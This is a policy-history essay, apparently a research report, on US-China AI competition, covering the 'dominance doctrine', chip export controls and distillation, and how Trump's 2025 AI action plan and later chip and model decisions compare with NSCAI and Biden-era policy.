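Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that AGI would produce a permanent winner. People who hold this view usually expect AI systems to take over most of the work of improving AI. They think the leader's systems would then improve faster than anyone else's, so even a lead of a few months would keep growing. The leader would use its better AI to invent weapons that its rivals cannot counter.

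So far, followers have caught up with particular advances within months, but by then the leaders have moved on. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. Yet *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models had still not matched o1 on some kinds of task after 11 months. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, calls this "perpetual catch-up".

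Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains why following is easier than overtaking. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax combined. A company with less computing power could try to keep up by inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods or training on the answers that its rivals' models produce. It has no clear advantage in inventing methods, since most experiments need a lot of computing power and richer companies can copy good ideas too.

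Training on a rival's answers, often called distillation, helps the follower more. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%. It trailed R1 by more on difficult science questions, scoring 62.1% to R1's 71.5%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models.

Epoch guesses that distillation could make a company's computing power several times more effective, which would not close a tenfold gap. If a company has a tenth of its rival's computing power and distillation triples the value of each chip, it still has the equivalent of less than a third of its rival's. The leader can also keep its best model private so that followers cannot copy it.

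The doctrine's main assumption is still untested. In April 2026 Epoch thought AI was speeding up AI research only a little, but expected this effect to grow within a few years and possibly widen the gap. Rendall and colleagues note the counterargument that espionage could make any lead short-lived. But a thief would need many chips to run a stolen model widely.

### What did the chip controls change?

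The gap between US and Chinese AI narrowed in 2024, while the October 2022 export controls were in force. How well the controls worked can't be judged from the size of the gap, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which BIS had allowed China to buy until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence that the first version of the rules was weak than that chip controls cannot work.

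Chinese executives have said that export controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Tang Jie of Zhipu has since said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be "actually widening". Epoch AI expects export controls and China's slow progress in making its own chips to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years. Epoch AI also lists ways around the controls, such as smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud.

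The controls on chipmaking equipment had mixed results too. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, well beyond the limit BIS had tried to impose on Chinese factories. But making chips for one phone model is much easier than making enough AI chips to fill data centres.

The controls probably deprived Chinese companies of a good deal of computing power, but they were not the only cause of the shortage. American companies had far more money and would have built more data centres anyway. The controls also did little to stop Chinese engineers from learning American methods or training their own models on American models' answers.

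### Which predictions held?

In 2021 the NSCAI forecast that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. China has since come much closer but is not ahead, so the forecast is still unresolved. The commission's theory that the company with the most users and data keeps extending its lead has held up less well, because DeepSeek came close to OpenAI in January 2025 with far fewer users.

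Estimates of a long American lead have proved the least accurate. In 2024 the USCC cited estimates of one to two years, and Paul Scharre of CNAS used a figure of 18 to 24 months to illustrate his argument about the Pentagon. Raschka puts R1, released a few months later, 130 days behind the best closed model. Michael Kuiken was therefore right to tell his fellow commissioners that China's progress might surprise them, though that progress was not evidence of an AGI programme.

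Paul Triolo and Graham Webster expected in 2017 that private companies would matter more than government planners, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have largely proved them right. Treasury officials thought China would keep catching up despite the chip controls, and its models have. But China could not quickly replace American chips, as the officials' opponents at the National Security Council had predicted.

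China's State Council wanted some Chinese AI technologies to reach a world-leading level by 2025. Chinese open-weight models had done so by then, and the country has about four years left to meet the council's 2030 target.

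## How much of the 2025 framing was inherited?

Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed a short order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. In the passage the Benton Institute reproduces, he made global AI "dominance" the national goal and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for it. He did not mention China, chip exports, immigration or allies. The only mention of safety was in the title of a Biden order he had already revoked.

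The plan followed in July. In the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), which carries the words "Winning the Race" above its title, officials wrote that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compared it to the space race. It covers most of the subjects that the earlier documents had covered:

| Matter | NSCAI report, 2021 | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Trump's action plan, July 2025 |
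|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | "Embrace the AI competition and organize to win it" | "Lead the world's development" of trustworthy AI | "Unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance |
| China by name | Yes, as "an AI peer in many areas" | No, only "strategic competitors" | Yes, though Trump's opening quotation has "global competitors" |
| Safety | "Be quick, but don't hurry" (January 2021 draft) | "Appropriate safeguards" for agencies, voluntary tests for companies | Don't "smother" AI in bureaucracy, but test models for national security risks |
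| Chip exports | Stay "at least two generations ahead" | "Retain its lead"; no new controls | Deny "foreign adversaries" advanced computing |
| Talks with China | A regular high-level dialogue | None in the text, though officials had met in Geneva that May | None; "counter Chinese influence" in international bodies |
| Skilled immigration | Green cards for new science and engineering PhDs | Faster visas, as a security priority | No proposal |
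| Allies | Joint "presumptive denial" of chipmaking tools | A shared framework of rules | Sell to countries in "America's AI alliance" |

The plan differs most on immigration, where the NSCAI and Biden both had proposals and Trump's officials had none. Only the NSCAI had proposed talks with China. The plan is at least as strict as the memorandum on chip exports. Ford (2025) summed up the plan's aim in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* as supremacy "in the race with China", which would also describe the NSCAI's aim.

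Trump's officials also had an idea of winning similar to the NSCAI's. They wrote that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The NSCAI had expected a few platforms to dominate the market. Both arguments are about market share, and neither depends on AGI. But the idea is common in the technology industry and the two groups could have reached it separately, so the similarity alone doesn't show that anyone borrowed it.

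### Borrowed wording and familiar officials

In the January order, Trump borrowed most clearly from his own 2019 order, reusing its formula with "dominance" in place of "leadership". Others had already used "dominance" about AI, including Jacob Helberg at the USCC's hearing in February 2024 and Chuck Schumer that May. But Trump had been promising "energy dominance" since 2017, so he did not need to get the word from them.

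One of the NSCAI's proposals survived into the action plan. The commissioners wanted a national research infrastructure to give universities computing power they could not afford. Biden's government started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and Trump's officials proposed making it a long-term programme. The plan inherited this idea, but the programme is domestic and has little to do with China.

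Helberg is the best example of someone who carried the framing from a commission into the administration. After championing the USCC's Manhattan Project proposal, he became the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs in 2025. His main AI project there has been Pax Silica, an arrangement with Japan, South Korea and other partners to secure the supply chain for chips. This is very different from the crash programme to build AGI that he had championed. Sullivan singled it out for praise in a January 2026 interview with The Verge, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*.

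The officials who signed the action plan had come by other routes. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had worked on AI policy in the White House during the first term, when Trump issued the 2019 order. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, had spent years in the Senate as a China hawk. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was a technology investor. Their careers suggest that the framing reached the 2025 White House mainly through Trump's first term, Congress and Silicon Valley. The commissions had helped make it respectable in all three, but that influence is hard to measure.

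### What happened to Biden's memorandum

On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in which Biden had commissioned the 2024 memorandum. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under that order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Neither of his orders revoked the memorandum by name. Most of its deadlines were still ahead, so people who had not written the instructions, and might not agree with them, would have had to carry them out.

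The AI Safety Institute, which Biden had put at the centre of the memorandum's safety work, survived under another name. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but left the centre in charge of voluntary testing and, like Biden, told it to look for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

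The action plan gave the same centre more of this work. It also called for research into how AI systems reach their answers and how to control them, and for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. Sullivan told The Verge that the administration had "largely abandoned the safety agenda", but he thought it had continued Biden's approach to AI and biological weapons.

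Trump did not keep Biden's policy on talent. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, the main route by which American technology companies hire skilled foreigners. Sullivan described the administration's measures as a "not welcome" sign. The NSCAI would have objected too, since it regarded foreign scientists as one of America's main advantages over China.

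### The reversal on chip sales

By the logic of a race, Trump should have tightened the chip controls or at least left them alone. He did tighten them at first. In April 2025 his officials blocked Nvidia's H20, the modified chip that the Biden administration had let the company sell in China. They then spent about nine months loosening the policy:

| Date | What the administration did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
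| April 2025 | Required a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Dropped Biden's "AI diffusion" rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25% cut | Looser |
| January 2026 | Replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips like the H200 | Looser |
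| November 2026 | Restricted chips for data centres abroad that Chinese companies could use remotely | Tighter |

The diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. In July, Axios' *White House loosens export control grip* (2025) described industry, labour groups and China hawks competing to influence whatever replaced it.

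The core of the October 2022 controls stayed in force. Trump's Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule, but kept the controls on chipmaking equipment and the limits on chip sales to China that Nvidia had designed the H20 to meet. Phenomenal World (2025) confuses the two sets of rules when it states that Commerce rescinded those chip limits and later blocked the H20 anyway. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, argued in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that the remaining controls still held China "a couple of generations" behind. Estevez helped write the controls, so he is not a neutral judge of them.

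The H200 decision was the larger break. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing described the H200 as the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, six times better than anything then available to China. Trump still withheld the newer Blackwell chips, in effect returning to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. Trump's version was more generous, because the H200 was only one generation behind Nvidia's best, while the earlier practice had kept rivals a couple of generations behind.

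The reasoning behind the sales also predated 2025. Biden's Treasury officials argued in 2022 for keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Lutnick made a similar case more bluntly in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The argument did not prevail until Trump returned to office, but both its supporters and its opponents in each administration thought they were competing with China.

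Unlike Biden's Treasury, however, the administration was motivated by revenue and bargaining power in trade talks. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* points out that an administration whose plan prioritizes technological leadership was selling China powerful hardware for a share of the proceeds. The Wire China describes the controls becoming leverage in trade negotiations. Officials who believed the race would decide the century would probably have demanded more than a quarter of Nvidia's H200 revenue in exchange for allowing the sales.

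Sullivan had not expected the export controls to be rolled back. In 2022 he had assembled officials to work through how an AI arms race with China might unfold, including the possible arrival of AGI. Every scenario assumed that the controls would continue. "I confess that we did not factor in the possibility" of a rollback, he told The Verge, calling it perhaps "a failure of imagination". As late as January 2025 he had said he was not worried about Trump making deals with technology companies to loosen the rules. His confidence was sensible, because Biden had built on controls from Trump's first term.

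He thought the decision made little commercial sense for the country. In 2022, when Nvidia was worth less than $400 billion by his account, it warned that the controls would cost it a great deal of money. Three years later it was worth trillions, so the controls did not ruin Nvidia, though it could have earned more without them. Brookings defended the decision, arguing that poorly designed export controls have often backfired on the country that imposed them.

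### What China was allowed to buy

A House committee published figures on the H200 policy in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), BIS had by 11 May approved the transfer of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military. By comparison, DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 weaker chips.

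The US approved these chips for sale, but it is unclear how many reached China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products there in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them.

By then a scandal had changed the politics. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid allegations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department responded with a rule on remote access, which CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) described as temporary. The rule extended licensing to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil to stop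 Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that the rule took effect on 19 November.

Biden's diffusion rule would have covered all five countries for much the same reason, so Trump's officials had brought back a small part of the rule they scrapped 18 months earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already pointed out in February that Washington was reopening chip sales to China while lawmakers tried to cut off Chinese access to cloud computing, and described "mixed signals" about US goals.

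Congress wanted to go further. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said that month that a consensus was growing in favour of limiting chip exports. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists the main bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track the chips to prevent smuggling. Trump's action plan had suggested exploring ways to verify where chips were. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed for the first time a group of chip bills that lawmakers hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

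Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". So the Treasury favored fewer controls, as it had in 2022, though Bessent had also complained that Commerce was too slow to restrict Megaspeed. The goal Sullivan set in 2022 now had firmer support among Republicans in Congress than in the White House.

### Did Biden's officials make safety look expendable?

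Biden's officials arguably made it easier for Trump's to reject AI safety rules, without meaning to. They warned that America could squander its lead over China, and they defended safety rules largely by arguing that the rules would help America move faster. Anyone who accepted the warning but doubted that the rules helped could argue for scrapping them. JD Vance, Trump's vice president, came close to making that argument in Paris in February 2025, when he said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

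The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* gives this reading some support. It finds "early signs" of the 2025 approach in the last months of Biden's term, when officials came to see the government mainly as an enabler of the AI industry, and it cites Sullivan's October 2024 speech. Sullivan wanted agencies to adopt commercial AI faster, but he also spent part of that speech defending tests and safeguards. AI Now itself calls the change in the federal position "a total reversal", and if that is right, Biden's policy can explain only part of the 2025 approach.

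*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 essay by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, argues that since 2022 policymakers around the world have embraced the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country can gain security by dismantling safety oversight and winning the AI race. His dates would place the belief's beginnings in Biden's term. Someone in Washington may have held it in 2023, but it was not Biden's policy, since his 2023 order and 2024 memorandum both added safety oversight.

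Abiri mostly asks whether the sacrifice works. He argues that a technical lead now disappears within months, that clear rules can help companies innovate, and that weaker oversight makes dangerous uses of AI more likely. The first claim fits the measurements of Chinese and American models since 2024. All three are good reasons to doubt the 2025 policy, but they don't show where it came from.

Trump's first stated reasons for changing course were also domestic. When Republicans promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, they complained that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". In his January 2025 order, Trump wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He could have dropped Biden's rules for these reasons even if nobody had mentioned a race with China. The evidence shows only that the race was a useful argument, made familiar during the Biden years,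 for a decision Trump's party had already taken.

### How clean was the break?

The other reading is that 2025 broke with a tradition that treated safety as part of leading in AI. Officials' writings support this reading better. The NSCAI devoted a chapter to making AI reliable, and Biden wanted to measure American success partly by the rules other countries adopted. Trump's officials still wanted to set international standards, but they treated most domestic rules as obstacles. Sullivan feared that the United States would be "virtually absent from the table" while China dominated the discussion of standards.

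The USCC does not fit this account, however. While Biden was still president, its members officially recommended a race to AGI without safety conditions, but the White House had not yet adopted the idea. Trump's action plan, which included a testing centre and research on controlling AI systems, was more cautious than the USCC's proposal.

The break also did not last in its original form. Sacks had complained of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win favourable regulation, and the administration had lobbied Republican state lawmakers to weaken AI safety bills. But in May 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Trump was quietly reviving government review of powerful models before their release, an idea from the Biden years that his officials had mocked. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June that he had signed an executive order setting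 up a framework for such reviews, which would be voluntary, as Biden's tests had been.

On 12 June the administration went further than Biden had by using an export control directive to restrict foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two new models from the American company Anthropic that had raised security concerns. Officials had promised to win the race by removing barriers, but the directive created one for a leading American competitor. Commerce lifted the directive after 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and warned that it undercut efforts to govern AI internationally.
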